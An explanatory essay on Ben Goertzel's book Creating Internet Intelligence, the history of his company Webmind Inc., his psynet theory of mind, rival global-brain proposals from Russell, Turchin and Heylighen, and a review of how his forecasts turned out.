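# Creating Internet Intelligence: Ben Goertzel's vision of an Internet mind and the design of Webmind

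## The book, the company and the idea of a global brain

*Creating Internet Intelligence* is a book by the mathematician and AI researcher Ben Goertzel on the hypothesis that the world's computer and communication networks will one day evolve into an autonomous intelligent system. Goertzel also tells engineers and scientists what they can do now to encourage this and influence the form it takes. From 1997 to 2001 he ran Webmind Inc., a New York start-up originally called Intelligenesis, and a large part of the book describes software that he and his team worked on. Most of this concerns Webmind, an AI program that was meant to run across many machines at once. The book also covers Webworld, a platform for simple evolving programs on a peer-to-peer network, in which ordinary computers communicate directly with one another without a central server directing them.

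The book belongs to a line of thought about the *global brain*, an intelligence spread over the planet's people, computers and networks. Peter Russell coined the term in his 1982 book *The Global Brain*. Writers on the subject disagree about which parts do the thinking. In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from about 1996, Goertzel distinguishes two versions. A *global Web mind* would be the Internet itself as an intelligent system, at first separate from its human users. A *global societal mind* would be human society as a whole acting as one mind, supported by computers, which is roughly what Russell meant. Goertzel thought the two might eventually merge, but he wanted to engineer the Web mind.

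### How the idea became a company

In late 1996 Goertzel was a research fellow at the University of Western Australia in Perth. Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst who had recently left her job to raise her children and write fiction, found some of his unfinished stories on the Web, but an article on the global brain interested her most. Goertzel (2001) tells this story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, which he wrote a week after the company closed. He does not give the article's title, but it may have been "WorldWideBrain", a rough draft he had posted on his website around that time.

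Goertzel believed that no single person could build a global brain, but that a sufficiently intelligent program running on the Internet could start one. In early 1997 he moved back to the United States to write such a program with Pazer and another friend, John Pritchard, who soon left to develop his own software. Pazer had a more commercial idea. As an analyst, she had seen her firm's number-crunchers work in one room while people like her read the news in another, and she asked whether Goertzel's software could combine the two into a single market forecast. He said it could, and that this was easy compared with human-level intelligence. The young company therefore set out to build a thinking machine and sell something simpler in the meantime.

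The trade press of the time supports Goertzel's account of how central the grand vision was. He wrote that account afterwards, when a founder might well exaggerate the vision's importance, but John Rogers was reporting before Webmind's commercial launch. Rogers described a product for analysing text from company networks, data feeds and the Internet, and also repeated the company's claim that the technology would help turn the Internet into a "collective mind of sorts".

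The company lasted about four years. Goertzel's curriculum vitae lists him at the firm from 1997, but the seed money, which came from Pazer's family and covered a few months, arrived only in early 1998. A *Wall Street Journal* column by Tom Petzinger then attracted money from wealthy readers, and a small Chicago venture capital firm invested in early 1999. On 22 April 1999 the company, then still called Intelligenesis, appointed Andy Siciliano as chief executive. Siciliano had run foreign exchange at the bank UBS, and he invested substantial money of his own. The staff grew to 130, of whom 60 worked in Brazil. In the summer of 2000 an overseas media company agreed to invest, but it pulled out after eight months of negotiation over the details. Webmind Inc. closed on 2 April 2001. In its announcement, the company blamed the media firm's withdrawal and said that management would very probably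 file for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the American procedure for liquidating a business. Goertzel writes in his essay that Siciliano's circle had lined up replacement money, but a major part of it later fell through when a minor scandal about one of the investors reached the news.

### From essay to draft to book

The book came out almost nine months after the company closed, but Goertzel had been working towards it since before the company existed. The earliest of the main texts is his essay on global Web intelligence. One online library lists it as *World Wide Brain* (2002), but he must have written it before then, because in it he promises a public prototype of Webmind for mid-1997, mentions a book of his due out in 1997, and gives an example of someone setting out to build a supercomputer "in 1996". He also says he had arrived at the Webmind design over the previous year. So he seems to have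 had the name and an outline of the software before he had a company to build it.

A book-length draft, *Wild Computing: Steps Toward a Philosophy of Internet Intelligence* (1999), came next. Its title page is dated March 1997 to March 1999 and lists Goertzel as chairman and chief technology officer of Intelligenesis, so he wrote it during the company's first two years. Most chapters began as informal articles that he e-mailed to colleagues and acquaintances to clarify his own ideas. His curriculum vitae lists it as a forthcoming book from Plenum Press, dated 2000.

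The book was published under a new title, with "Wild Computing" moved into the subtitle. The publisher's record dates the hardcover to 31 December 2001 and the copyright, held by Kluwer Academic/Plenum, to 2002, which is why some catalogues give 2001 and others 2002. Five of the draft's nine chapter titles appear almost word for word among the book's fifteen. The titles with no counterpart in the draft include "Webworld", "Webmind on the Commercial Net" and "Toward Superhuman Intelligence". The openly available draft is therefore a fair guide to the book's general ideas, but a poorer one to what Goertzel thought after two more years of building software.

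After an introductory chapter, *Creating Internet Intelligence* has three parts. "Mind as Network" contains a definition of intelligence, some philosophy of mind, and Goertzel's own theory of how minds work. "Reconceptualizing the Internet" applies that theory to the Internet, with chapters on the network as a computer, its economy and the emerging global brain. "Building Internet Minds and Worlds" covers engineering, starting with languages in which programs could exchange knowledge and requests, followed by Webworld and then Webmind. The chapter on Webmind is 46 pages long, by far the longest in the book, according to page numbers in a bookseller's listing reproduced in the mailing-list post *Goertzel's New Book* (Anand, 2002). The last chapter, *An Initial Architecture for Internet Intelligence*, is only four pages long. In it Goertzel summarises his expectations for the next stage of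 the Internet and says he is sure to get some of it wrong.

Carl Henning Reschke, who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, found it an easy and inspiring read but thought some parts looked "stuck together". That is not surprising given how the draft came about, and Goertzel had said in its introduction that he did not want to force a false unity on the material.

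### Wild computing

The phrase "wild computing" comes from a philosophical scheme in *Wild Computing*. Goertzel borrowed four levels of being from the philosopher Kent Palmer and matched each of them to something in computing:

| Palmer's level | In computing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure being | Data | What is simply there, such as a stored file |
| Process being | Programs | Activity that changes over time, such as a calculation on one machine |
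| Hyper being | Network computing | Activity that exists only through constant traffic among machines |
| Wild being | Emergent Internet intelligence | What happens when many intelligent programs interact across the network |

Network computing is the least familiar of these. Goertzel's example is a website of the future that takes a customer's money and does none of the work itself, because it contracts the job out to programs on other machines. No single computer holds the whole activity. Wild computing begins when large numbers of such programs respond to one another, and the network as a whole starts to show organised behaviour that nobody wrote into any of the parts. The word for this is *emergent*. Reschke puts it more plainly and describes wild computing as populations of agents that live and interact on the Internet and so form one large computer. (An *agent* here is a small program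 that acts on its own and interacts with others.)

Messages on the Internet arrive in no fixed order, and anyone who stopped the network to record its complete state would interfere with what they were measuring. Goertzel therefore concluded that programmers would have to work with large-scale patterns that any one observer could understand only in part.

The first three rows of the table describe things that already existed in 1999, but the Internet's wild being was still a forecast. Palmer's scheme names it but does not explain why many interacting programs should produce a mind. To explain this, Goertzel relied on a definition of intelligence and a theory of mind that he had developed as an academic.

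### Intelligence and the psynet model

In *The Structure of Intelligence* (1993), Goertzel complained that psychologists had written a great deal about intelligence but surprisingly little about what it is or how to measure it. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. This definition doesn't refer to brains or people, so a computer network could in principle be intelligent. It also makes intelligence a matter of degree, since goals and environments can be more or less complex.

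The definition also does not require a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a program must imitate a person in conversation. Goertzel thought that even a well-taught Webmind might fail, because it might never be able to talk like a human about the smell of the air on a spring day, but he did not think this mattered. He preferred a program that could talk intelligently about being a computer. The word "goals" in the definition is harder to apply to the Internet. People and companies have goals, but a network of machines with millions of owners does not have any in an obvious sense, so anyone who calls it intelligent has to say what its goals are.

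Goertzel set out his theory of how a mind works, the *psynet model*, in four academic books before he started the company. In this model, a mind is a network of agents that recognise patterns in one another. His early texts call these agents "magicians" because they can transform, create or destroy one another. When some agents detect a regularity in what others are doing, that regularity becomes a new agent, which acts on its neighbours.

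Goertzel uses a small example to explain how a memory or a belief could last in a mind where everything is constantly turning into something else. Agent A can turn B into an A, and agent B can turn A into a B. If both act at the same moment, the old B becomes an A and the old A becomes a B. There is again one of each, so the arrangement persists although neither original survives, and the pair can repeat this indefinitely. Larger groups can persist in the same way as long as their members keep producing one another. Goertzel calls such a group *autopoietic*, or self-producing. If the group also recovers from small disturbances, it is an *attractor*, a pattern of behaviour to which a system keeps returning. In the psynet model, all the seemingly solid contents of a mind are attractors of this kind.

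To form a mind, self-producing groups also have to organise themselves into what Goertzel calls a *dual network*, two structures laid over each other. One is a hierarchy, in which simple patterns combine into more complex ones that help to control them. In vision, for instance, the brain builds shapes out of lines and scenes out of shapes. The other is a web of associations, in which each item connects to related items, as in human memory. For the two to fit together, the associations have to form clusters, and clusters of clusters, that line up with the levels of the hierarchy.

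In the essay, Goertzel applies this to the Web. Pages would sit at the bottom, with categories and then broader categories above them, as in Yahoo's 1990s directory. Links would join pages with related content. Unlike Yahoo's directory, the structure would keep rearranging itself. Moving a page would change both its category and its neighbours, and could improve one while making the other worse.

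New patterns come from evolution, in which parts of the network vary and recombine and the useful results survive. Self-production then maintains these patterns. Goertzel held that a healthy mind needs a balance between the two processes, since too much self-production closes it off from the world and too much outside pressure leaves it uncreative.

Goertzel made the very strong claim that a network of this kind is both necessary and sufficient for mind, but his support for it was much weaker. He acknowledged in the same essay that nobody had demonstrated the model empirically in any specific and definitive way, and he rested his case on its consistency with what was known from psychology, neurobiology and computer science. Such consistency is fairly easy to achieve for a theory so abstract that it is meant to cover brains, robots and the World Wide Web. Reschke also noted that the book makes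 many passing allusions to evolution but never explicitly discusses evolutionary principles, which he thought might well affect what happens when adaptive agents interact.

By 2001 Goertzel was fairly modest about the model. He had tried for years to turn it into a rigorous mathematical theory and failed, and he wrote that it "didn't tell you exactly how to build a thinking machine". It ruled out some approaches and pointed in a general direction, but left the engineers to choose which agents to build and how many.

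## Goertzel's case that the Internet could become a mind

The psynet model does not specify what a mind should run on, and in the 1990s Goertzel proposed the Internet. He gives his reasons most fully in the essay on global Web intelligence, much of which he reused in the 1999 draft. He argues that a mind is a pattern that could run on many kinds of hardware, but that it needs a great deal of it, and only the world's networked computers together had enough. He thought those computers still lacked the right organisation, which engineers would have to supply.

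### A pattern that needs a lot of hardware

In the essay, Goertzel describes mind as made of abstract pattern. A brain or a computer can realise such a pattern, but neither is itself a mind, and a mind running on computers would be just as good as one running on neurons. In *Mind as Network and Emergence*, a chapter of the draft, Goertzel (1999) adds that the pattern has to emerge from something, so the choice of hardware still matters.

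One objection to Goertzel's case is that a network of computers might behave intelligently without experiencing anything. Goertzel considered it useless to ask whether digital systems can be conscious, and he believed that everything, including rocks, has some degree of awareness. The rest of his case doesn't depend on this belief, because a system might achieve complex goals with or without inner experience. His argument is therefore fairly safe if "mind" means intelligence, but much less so if it also means experience.

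Goertzel next raises what he calls the problem of scale. In his view, the best computers of the time were nowhere near as powerful as a chicken's brain, so AI researchers had to test their programs on very simple problems. They couldn't tell whether a program that worked would also handle realistic problems, or whether one that failed would have worked on a bigger computer. Goertzel also expected threshold effects, in which a process that is inefficient in a small system becomes vastly more efficient above a certain size. He says there are solid mathematical grounds for this but does not set them out. Later experience supports the general point, since language models became far more capable as developers gave them more computing power and data.

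### The supercomputer that ages before it is finished

Goertzel calculates how quickly an enormous computer, built to provide the scale that intelligence may need, would fall behind newer chips. In his example, engineers start wiring together 100,000 of the best available chips in 1996 and take three years to finish. If chip speed doubles every 18 months, then after *t* years the machine equals 100,000 ÷ 2^(*t*/1.5) new chips. When it is finished in 1999, after two doublings, it equals only 25,000 current chips. By 2002, after four doublings, it equals 6,250 (he gives "around 6,500").

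This is a good argument about cost. A machine whose hardware stays fixed falls behind a system whose parts people keep replacing, and computer owners on the Internet are always replacing theirs at their own expense. In the draft, Goertzel adds the case of Thinking Machines, which made a parallel supercomputer called the Connection Machine. The company went bankrupt and tried to start again by selling software that made a network of ordinary workstations behave like a Connection Machine. The network was less efficient but delivered more computing power for the money.

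The calculation does not rule out a purpose-built thinking machine, because if 100,000 chips from 1996 were enough for a mind, they would still be enough in 2002, even though faster chips existed. The result also depends heavily on construction taking three years. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had built a machine with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. At Goertzel's rate of progress, a machine built that quickly would lose only about a seventh of its relative value before it was switched on.

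### Did the Net have the power in 1996?

Goertzel also claims that the computers connected to the Web together already had enough power for human-level intelligence. He doesn't calculate this, but he supplies most of the numbers. He estimates that the brain has between 10^11 and 10^13 neurons, and that a typical workstation could simulate hundreds of "formal" neurons, which are very simple mathematical models of real ones. If each workstation simulated 500, simulating even 10^11 neurons would take 10^11 ÷ 500 = 200 million machines.

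The Internet was much smaller than that when Goertzel proposed his "WorldWideBrain", which Heise's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* dates to 1996. Gray (1996), in *Internet Growth*, lists 9.5 million hosts (computers with their own Internet addresses) for January of that year, and *Hobbes' Internet Timeline v3.3* lists 12.9 million for July. The Net was therefore between 15 and 21 times too small. To make up the difference in July, each host would have had to simulate nearly 8,000 neurons.

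Most of the assumptions here favour Goertzel. They treat every host as a fully available workstation and use his lowest figure for the brain. With his highest figure, the requirement rises to 20 billion machines. He also says an accurate real-time model of one neuron needs about as much power as a low-end workstation. If the inner workings of neurons matter for thought, which he leaves open, the Net would have needed at least 100 billion machines. Many of the listed hosts were also unreachable. The survey team sent test signals to 1% of them and estimated from the replies that only 1.7 million machines were connected and responding in January 1996, which makes the shortfall more than a hundredfold.

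The surveyors corrected their early counts after adopting a better method in January 1998. The claim still fails with the corrected counts, because the new method found only 29.7 million hosts that month, two years after the first count used here.

Three more years of growth make a large difference, however. Marine (1999), in *new host count data*, reports 43.2 million hosts for January 1999 and 56.2 million for July. By Goertzel's own rule, each machine would also have been four times as fast as in 1996:

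| Date | Hosts | Simple neurons per machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 9.5 million | 500 | 4.7 billion |
| July 1996 | 12.9 million | 500 | 6.4 billion |
| January 1999 | 43.2 million | 2,000 | 86 billion |
| July 1999 | 56.2 million | 2,000 | 112 billion |

So the total passes 10^11 around the middle of 1999. In the draft he finished that March, Goertzel wrote that "just barely, we have the firepower needed to implement a mind". This was roughly right on his most favourable figures, though the same claim had been wrong by more than a factor of ten when he first made it. The sum leaves out the slow connections between machines and measures only raw capacity, which he never thought was enough.

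### Why a Web full of agents does not yet think

Goertzel divides the history of the Internet into phases according to what people could exchange immediately. Before the Web, they could immediately exchange only short texts, by e-mail or in Usenet discussion groups, and had to fetch pictures, programs and long documents as separate files. The Web made pictures, sound and long texts immediately available, but programs still came as files, and each ran only on certain kinds of computer.

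In the third phase, programs travel immediately too. He calls this the *Active Web* in the essay and "network computing" in the draft, and he thought it had just begun. A Web page could now contain a small program, written in the new language Java, that would run on almost any machine that opened the page. Agents he called "knowbots" would travel the Web and do specialised jobs for their owners. The Web would change from a kind of global book into one enormous piece of software.

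The fourth phase, the global Web mind, begins when the programs and agents of the Active Web lock into a lasting overall pattern, with emergent forms of memory and thought. Goertzel insists that this is different from a Web with many intelligent agents on it, because the Web does not think by means of an agent that runs on one computer or local network. He compares the Web to the brain's cortex, which consists of many small columns of neurons and would not work if they were wired together at random. The parts of the Web would likewise need the right organisation, which for him meant the combined hierarchy and web of associations in the psynet model.

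This distinction is still useful in 2026. AI agents now search the Web and write software for people, sometimes working in large teams, which is close to what he expected of the Active Web. But these agents serve many owners, and no shared memory or set of goals joins them all into a single system.

### Seeding the change

Nobody controls the Web, so nobody could impose the right organisation from above. Goertzel wanted to "seduce" it towards intelligence by persuading people to run his software on their websites. He called these sites MindSites. Each would keep rearranging the links among its own pages and search related sites for new links. The University of Western Australia's MindSite, for example, would keep a short index of the kinds of information at the University of South Australia's, without having to copy the site. Activity in one site would spread to others, so that together they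 would work like one large Webmind.

Goertzel thought that a MindSite could develop something like a self. It would compare the pages another site sent it with that site's overall contents, and the difference would indicate what the other site took the MindSite to be about. These outside views, together with the MindSite's view of itself, would make up its self-image. Similar views would cluster into a few "subselves", each with its own way of handling requests. Goertzel gave the example of his own website, which attracted academics interested in the mind, some science fiction readers, and fans of the actress Julie Delpy.

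It is less clear that the Web needed seeding at all. In the same essay, Goertzel says that a Web mind may soon emerge spontaneously, without any collective effort. This is hard to reconcile with his point about randomly wired columns. In the draft, he says the truth almost certainly lies somewhere between the view that networks are merely a good place to build AI and the view that their spread leads to intelligence automatically. If so, engineers would be speeding up the change and influencing its character, which is a weaker reason to act than if it could not happen without them. He did expect their influence to last, comparing the Web to an infant in its formative years.

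MindSites would also have had trouble getting started. Their main benefit comes from exchanges with other MindSites, so the first few owners would have had little reason to install the software. Goertzel later suspected that the same problem had held back the Semantic Web, a plan for site owners to label their pages in a form that computers could interpret. He discussed it around 2011 when he interviewed the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, in a conversation available on the website of the think tank IEET. Goertzel thought the Semantic Web was only useful once a large share of sites took part, and owners had no immediate reason to go first.

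### From a separate mind to fusion

Goertzel expected the Web mind to develop in two stages. In Phase One it would be a separate being that people would deal with through computer terminals and perhaps virtual-reality headsets. It would be humanity's first chance to interact with a highly intelligent nonhuman, though it would still have a good deal of humanity in it because its memory would consist of pages people had written.

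In Phase Two, people would become part of the Web mind, which Goertzel thought could happen in two ways. The first is physical, through implants, new sensory devices or the transfer of human minds into computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already suggested that people would "download" themselves and live as individuals without bodies. Goertzel thought they would also partly merge with one another, inside an alien intelligence of their own making. The second way needs no new equipment. As people do more of their work and leisure online, their habits become part of the Web mind's memory, and it can influence them through the software they use all day. Goertzel thought this was already starting. He did not think people would resist for long, just as they were not going back to typewriters. He expected physical fusion in the end, but admitted that this was optimistic speculation.

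In the published book, Goertzel keeps this sequence but predicts a greater change. The essay and the draft compare the coming change to the emergence of tools, language or civilisation. In the book he ranks the global brain above all of these, since he expects it to bring about "the obsolescence of the human race as we know it", with a new and more powerful "order of being" taking over. He calls the fusion of human and machine intelligence another metasystem transition, Valentin Turchin's term for a step at which former wholes become parts of a larger controlling system. In the draft he imagines an AI system spread over tens of thousands of company networks, and in the book he adds tens of millions of home computers.

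Goertzel (2002) is more cautious about the details. In the last chapter, he places what he calls the Intelligent Internet between the Internet of his day and a "vaguely-comprehensible" future of fusion. He expects to make far more errors about the later stages than about the next one.

### How the forecasts turned out

Some of his forecasts were specific enough to check. In the introduction to the 1999 draft, he wrote that Internet-based AI could surpass human beings in general intelligence over the next decade if people developed and implemented his ideas. He knew that the AI pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s had been far too optimistic, and he blamed their failure partly on poor hardware. By 2009 no program came close. Webmind Inc. had closed well before then, so arguably nobody met his condition, but other groups with other ideas had not succeeded either. By late 2026 the leading AI systems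 do outperform most people at a wide range of intellectual work, but they arrived many years after his deadline and learn by methods quite different from his.

He also predicted in the draft that the first phase of the Web mind was "maybe five to twenty years" away, or between 2004 and 2019. None had appeared by 2026. Even people who find the idea plausible describe the global brain as something to come. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that AI systems will connect people, cloud platforms and everyday devices into one or more global brains. In a later book, Goertzel writes that early general-purpose AI systems will combine with groups of people and more specialised programs to form a global brain.

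His forecast about the Turing test was wrong in the opposite direction. In the draft he thought a program was unlikely to pass until engineers could give it a human-like body. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran two experiments in which people held five-minute text conversations with a human and a program at the same time, then decided which was the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a human-like persona, but only 36% of the time without the persona. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56% with the same instructions, and ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, reached 23%. Five minutes is a short test, but neither model had a body. Goertzel assumed that a program would need human-like experience to talk as people do, but the models learned to do so from what people had written.

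Goertzel came closest to the truth about where an artificial mind would get its knowledge. He regarded the Web's pages as a fair sample of human thought and feeling, and expected the Web mind to find subtle patterns in them. He compared the result to the psychologist Carl Jung's collective unconscious, a store of mental forms that all people share. Today's language models similarly learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the Web.

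He did not foresee where they would run. Companies train and operate the leading models in their own data centres, on very large numbers of chips with fast connections between them. These data centres are much more like the supercomputer he had argued against than a network of websites and home computers. The companies accept that their chips will age, and they keep buying new ones.

By the time of the interview with Heylighen, Goertzel had changed his mind about this. He told Heylighen that someone would probably create human-level AI within a few decades, on a fairly modest network of computers, with the Internet as a background resource. Heylighen thought the Internet was the more important part, because such an AI could not solve many real-life problems without the data people had put online. Developers of language models have so far needed both the companies' machines and the writing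 of millions of people.

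## Other views of the global brain and their disputes with Goertzel

Heylighen was one of several writers who had reached the idea of a global brain independently of Goertzel. In the 1999 draft, Goertzel says he was struck most by how little they disagreed in their e-mail discussions. Almost everyone expected the Web to organise itself more and more and to draw people into its intelligence. But they differed on what would do the thinking, and some were more worried than Goertzel about the result.

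### Russell and Turchin

Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, expected the global brain's thinking to come from people. *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (Gottfried Mayer-Kress and C. Barczys, 1995) summarises his observation that a new level of organisation sometimes appears when about ten billion units, such as the atoms in a simple cell or the cells in the human cortex, become tightly but flexibly connected. With 5.7 billion people alive in 1994, humanity seemed to be approaching that number. Computers mattered to Russell only as links between people, and he thought meditation would do more to bring about the collective mind.

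This is hard to test. The world's population has since passed eight billion, but Russell's threshold is approximate, and it is unclear how tightly people would have to be connected. Mayer-Kress and Barczys kept his idea but gave computers an active role in processing information alongside people. In their version, a person at a workstation is the equivalent of a neuron. A particular group of users who respond to news of a regional crisis on the network works like a set of neurons that have learned to fire together.

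Valentin Turchin, a Russian computer scientist, saw all of evolution as a series of metasystem transitions, each passing control to a higher level. In his 1977 book *The Phenomenon of Science*, he predicted that the next one would join people into a "superbeing". As Heylighen explains in his article for Heise, Turchin thought this was already happening through the growing connections between people's nervous systems. He hoped that direct links between brains would eventually let people share the collective awareness that spiritual traditions had long sought. He also expected the idea to upset most people.

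### A Web that learns from its readers

Heylighen, who worked at the Free University of Brussels, built on Turchin's theory but wanted a working mechanism. He complained in the same article that no proposal he had read made clear how the network would learn, think and solve problems. He had just described Goertzel's "WorldWideBrain", so the complaint applied to it too.

Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, proposed that the Web should learn as the brain was thought to. According to Hebb's rule, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active in close succession. The same could happen to links between pages, with readers supplying the activity. Principia Cybernetica's *Learning Webs*, a page on the website that Heylighen ran with Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn, lists three rules:

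- **Frequency:** when a reader goes from page A to page B, the link from A to B gets stronger.
- **Symmetry:** the link from B back to A also gets stronger, but by less.
- **Transitivity:** when the reader continues from B to C, a direct link from A to C appears or gets stronger.

Suppose A is a page about dogs, B is about animal behaviour and C is about nervous diseases in pets. For illustration, suppose every link starts at zero, and a followed link gains 1 point, a shortcut 0.5 and a reverse link 0.3. Ten readers go from dogs to behaviour to diseases. Ten more then use the new shortcut from dogs to diseases.

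| Link | After the first ten readers | After the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs to behaviour | 10 | 10 |
| Behaviour to diseases | 10 | 10 |
| Dogs to diseases | 5 | 15 |
| Behaviour to dogs | 3 | 3 |
| Diseases to behaviour | 3 | 3 |
| Diseases to dogs | 0 | 3 |

If pages display only links with at least 4 points, the first ten readers are enough to put a link on the dogs page that its author never made. After the next ten readers, it is the strongest link on that page, even though the software was given no information about the subject of any page.

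Johan Bollen tested these rules on a small scale. *Adaptive Hypertext Networks That Learn The Common Semantics Of Their Users* describes his network of the 150 most frequent English nouns, with random links between them. Visitors saw a word and chose, from a list of ten others, the one they most associated with it. The strongest links from "mind" led at first to "table", "order" and "figure", and by the end to "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". The network had largely settled after about 2,000 choices by an estimated 200 people.

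The list showed the strongest links first, so early choices could have reinforced themselves. But when Bollen repeated the experiment from different random starts, the resulting word clusters overlapped by 76.7% on average, so chance did not decide the outcome. He was less sure that the network represented anything real, and he had no conclusive evidence that it helped people find information faster.

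Heylighen and Bollen also wanted the Web to do some thinking of its own through *spreading activation*. A search would activate the pages that matched a reader's words, and those pages would pass some of their activation along their links, sending more through stronger links. Someone worried about a dog that licks mirrors could find a page about animals touching glass, even if the page contained none of the words "dog", "licking" or "mirror". In the small network, the clues "control" and "society" led to "government".

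Doing this across the whole Web would have been much harder. In Principia Cybernetica's *The Global Brain FAQ*, Heylighen acknowledges that websites would first have to agree on how to exchange information about their readers' movements and change one another's links. A central database could avoid this problem, but he thinks it would fit poorly with a self-organising network.

### Does a global brain need an AI at its centre?

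In Heylighen and Bollen's learning Web, most of the intelligence comes from the readers, and the software combines their choices. Heylighen calls this intelligence amplification, as opposed to AI, which tries to make a machine intelligent by itself. He thought it avoided a problem that had held AI back for decades, the need for programmers to enter knowledge by hand, because millions of people would supply that knowledge. Goertzel instead wanted a program that could understand the Web's contents and use them in its own thinking.

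Goertzel and Heylighen belonged to the Global Brain Group, which began in 1996 as a mailing list. According to the FAQ, they founded it together, but in *Francis Heylighen* Goertzel credits Heylighen alone. At first it had about ten members, all of whom had published on the subject.

The group held the First Global Brain Workshop in Brussels on 3–5 July 2001, three months after Webmind Inc. closed. The workshop's announcement, *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (2001), limited attendance to 30 people and asked for talks about systems whose intelligence was spread over many components rather than concentrated in one or a few. Goertzel, who was on the organising committee, gave a talk called "The Webmind AI Engine as the Cortex of the Global Brain". He planned to run the program on many machines, but a cortex still sounds rather like the concentrated component the organisers wanted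 to avoid.

The Global Brain Group's online abstracts (2001) show that even Goertzel's colleague Stephan Bugaj had a different emphasis. Bugaj expected the global brain to begin with "augmented humans", people with better interfaces and faster access to stored knowledge, and smart machines to come later.

Bruce Edmonds of Manchester Metropolitan University doubted that engineers could design a global brain. Brains evolved because they helped their owners survive in competition with others. The Internet as a whole has no rivals and doesn't reproduce, so on this view it cannot evolve a brain, although parts of it might. Anyone who tried to design intelligence into the whole would probably just get a computer. The objection is serious against the idea that a global brain will emerge by itself, but weaker against Goertzel's plan. Engineers have built many things that evolution did not, and Edmonds's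 abstract does not explain why intelligence should be an exception.

A simulation that Goertzel presented with two Russian colleagues also suggests that evolution needs some help. They gave simple Web agents the ability to communicate and learn, then let them evolve, but the agents did not use these abilities. When food was plentiful, they spent 80% of their time mating and 20% solving tasks to get food.

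Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin argued that machines would have to be at the centre of a very large global brain, as its best-connected parts. In mammals from mice to whales, the average distance between two neurons stays at about 2.6 connections, because neurons in bigger brains have more connections each. People can't keep adding connections in this way, since they can follow only one or two conversations at once and know about 200 people well. The argument only partly supports Goertzel, because a search engine has an enormous number of connections and doesn't need to be a mind.

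In the IEET interview with Heylighen around 2011, Goertzel recalled that people at the workshop had disagreed about whether a global brain already existed and whether anyone would have to engineer it. Heylighen thought that it partly existed already, and that it would emerge partly by itself and partly through clever engineering.

Goertzel and Heylighen differed more over what an AI would do. Goertzel suggested using one as the global brain's *global workspace*, a term from a theory of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts a difficult problem to all its specialised parts so that they can work on it together. A human brain can broadcast only one such problem at a time. Heylighen saw no reason why billions of people and computers should have this limitation, since they could work on many hard problems in parallel. Goertzel replied that problems far beyond any human might still need such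 a workspace, and Heylighen agreed that this was worth investigating.

Heylighen put more weight on the Internet's data than on any AI because he believed that real intelligence comes from constant interaction with a complex environment. He thought people with smartphones all over the world were the best way to get enough of that interaction. He compared Goertzel's planned AI to Watson, IBM's question-answering system, and suspected that both depended equally on what people had written. Goertzel answered that Watson only looked things up, whereas his AI would form ideas radically different from anything it had read. He expected such AIs to dominate the global brain eventually, and some of them to leave it behind.

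Today's language models support Goertzel on this point, since they can solve problems whose answers nobody has written down. Heylighen also said he did not believe that superintelligent, autonomous computers would emerge soon, which looks less plausible now than it did in 2011.

### Would it be sane?

Russell asked the mailing list whether the growing global brain would turn out "sane or insane". He compared humanity to a cancer, whose cells live at the expense of the body and kill it if they succeed. He thought people were doing the same to the planet because their self-centred, materialistic outlook had not caught up with their technology. If so, better computers would not help unless people changed too.

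Turchin largely agreed. In what he called his optimistic scenario, a calamity would be terrible enough to force people to change but would not destroy civilisation.

Mayer-Kress thought the comparison with cancer was a mistake, because cancer is a breakdown of coherence and even an embryonic global brain would be a coherent whole. He expected the parts of any complex system to act in their own interest, and to start supporting the larger system when this makes them better off, as people do when they pay taxes. This requires communication strong enough for the system to detect and stop those who break the rules. In a world with a global brain, he wrote, China would see that it was better not to introduce private cars on a large scale.

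China has since become the world's largest car market. This doesn't refute Mayer-Kress, who was describing a world with a working global brain, but it shows how much he takes for granted. He explains why a coherent global brain would not behave like a cancer, but Russell worried that selfish people would never produce one.

Goertzel tried to say what insanity would mean for a global brain. People usually call someone insane when that person's picture of the world differs too much from everyone else's. A global brain has no society of its own kind for comparison, so Goertzel treated its parts as subpersonalities and asked whether they understood one another or were "talking past" each other. On this view, sanity is an engineering problem. Programmers can design the parts to work together and repair them when they don't, which is much easier than repairing a human brain.

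He worried about who would pay for the engineering, since the most profitable Web mind might not be the sanest. He hoped that a saner Web mind would make humanity saner and so less likely to let greed take over. But a badly designed Web mind could instead make people greedier and less willing to fix it.

Goertzel does not specify how to measure whether the parts understand one another, or who would have the authority to repair a network with millions of owners. More importantly, his test covers only internal harmony, so a system whose parts cooperate perfectly could pass it and still pursue something terrible. A system could also easily pass if it were like the human superorganism in a satirical 1996 *Wired* interview, which an invented scientist called "a big, appallingly stupid fungus" that knew only how to eat and grow.

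At the workshop, Hibbard addressed the missing question of what goals the system should have. He proposed designing machines that valued human happiness and had no interest in promoting themselves. Like Goertzel, he expected companies to have other motives, and he expected the same of governments. His remedy, which relies heavily on the public, was to educate people so that they would resist.

### Would people stay free?

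Almost everyone on the mailing list thought a sane global brain would be a good thing, but Paulo Garrido, writing on a related list, disagreed. If society really became an organism with a brain, he wrote, "most probably we should KILL such a being". He regarded society as a tool for increasing the power and freedom of individuals, and he argued that an organism has to restrict its parts, in this case people, to exist. He would make an exception only for a system that increased everyone's freedom.

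Goertzel found this somewhat paranoid in tone but well thought out. He answered in the draft that every major social change creates some freedoms and removes others, and that people have no objective way to compare them. That is a fairly weak reply to someone who fears having "no reason to live".

When Goertzel raised the same worry years later in the IEET interview, Heylighen gave a more definite answer. He said that people would have as much freedom as they wanted because they could choose how much to delegate, just as users of a search engine can take the first result in a ranked list or keep scrolling. He made a related point in the FAQ, that a global brain depends on diversity because it would be no smarter than one person if everyone made the same choices.

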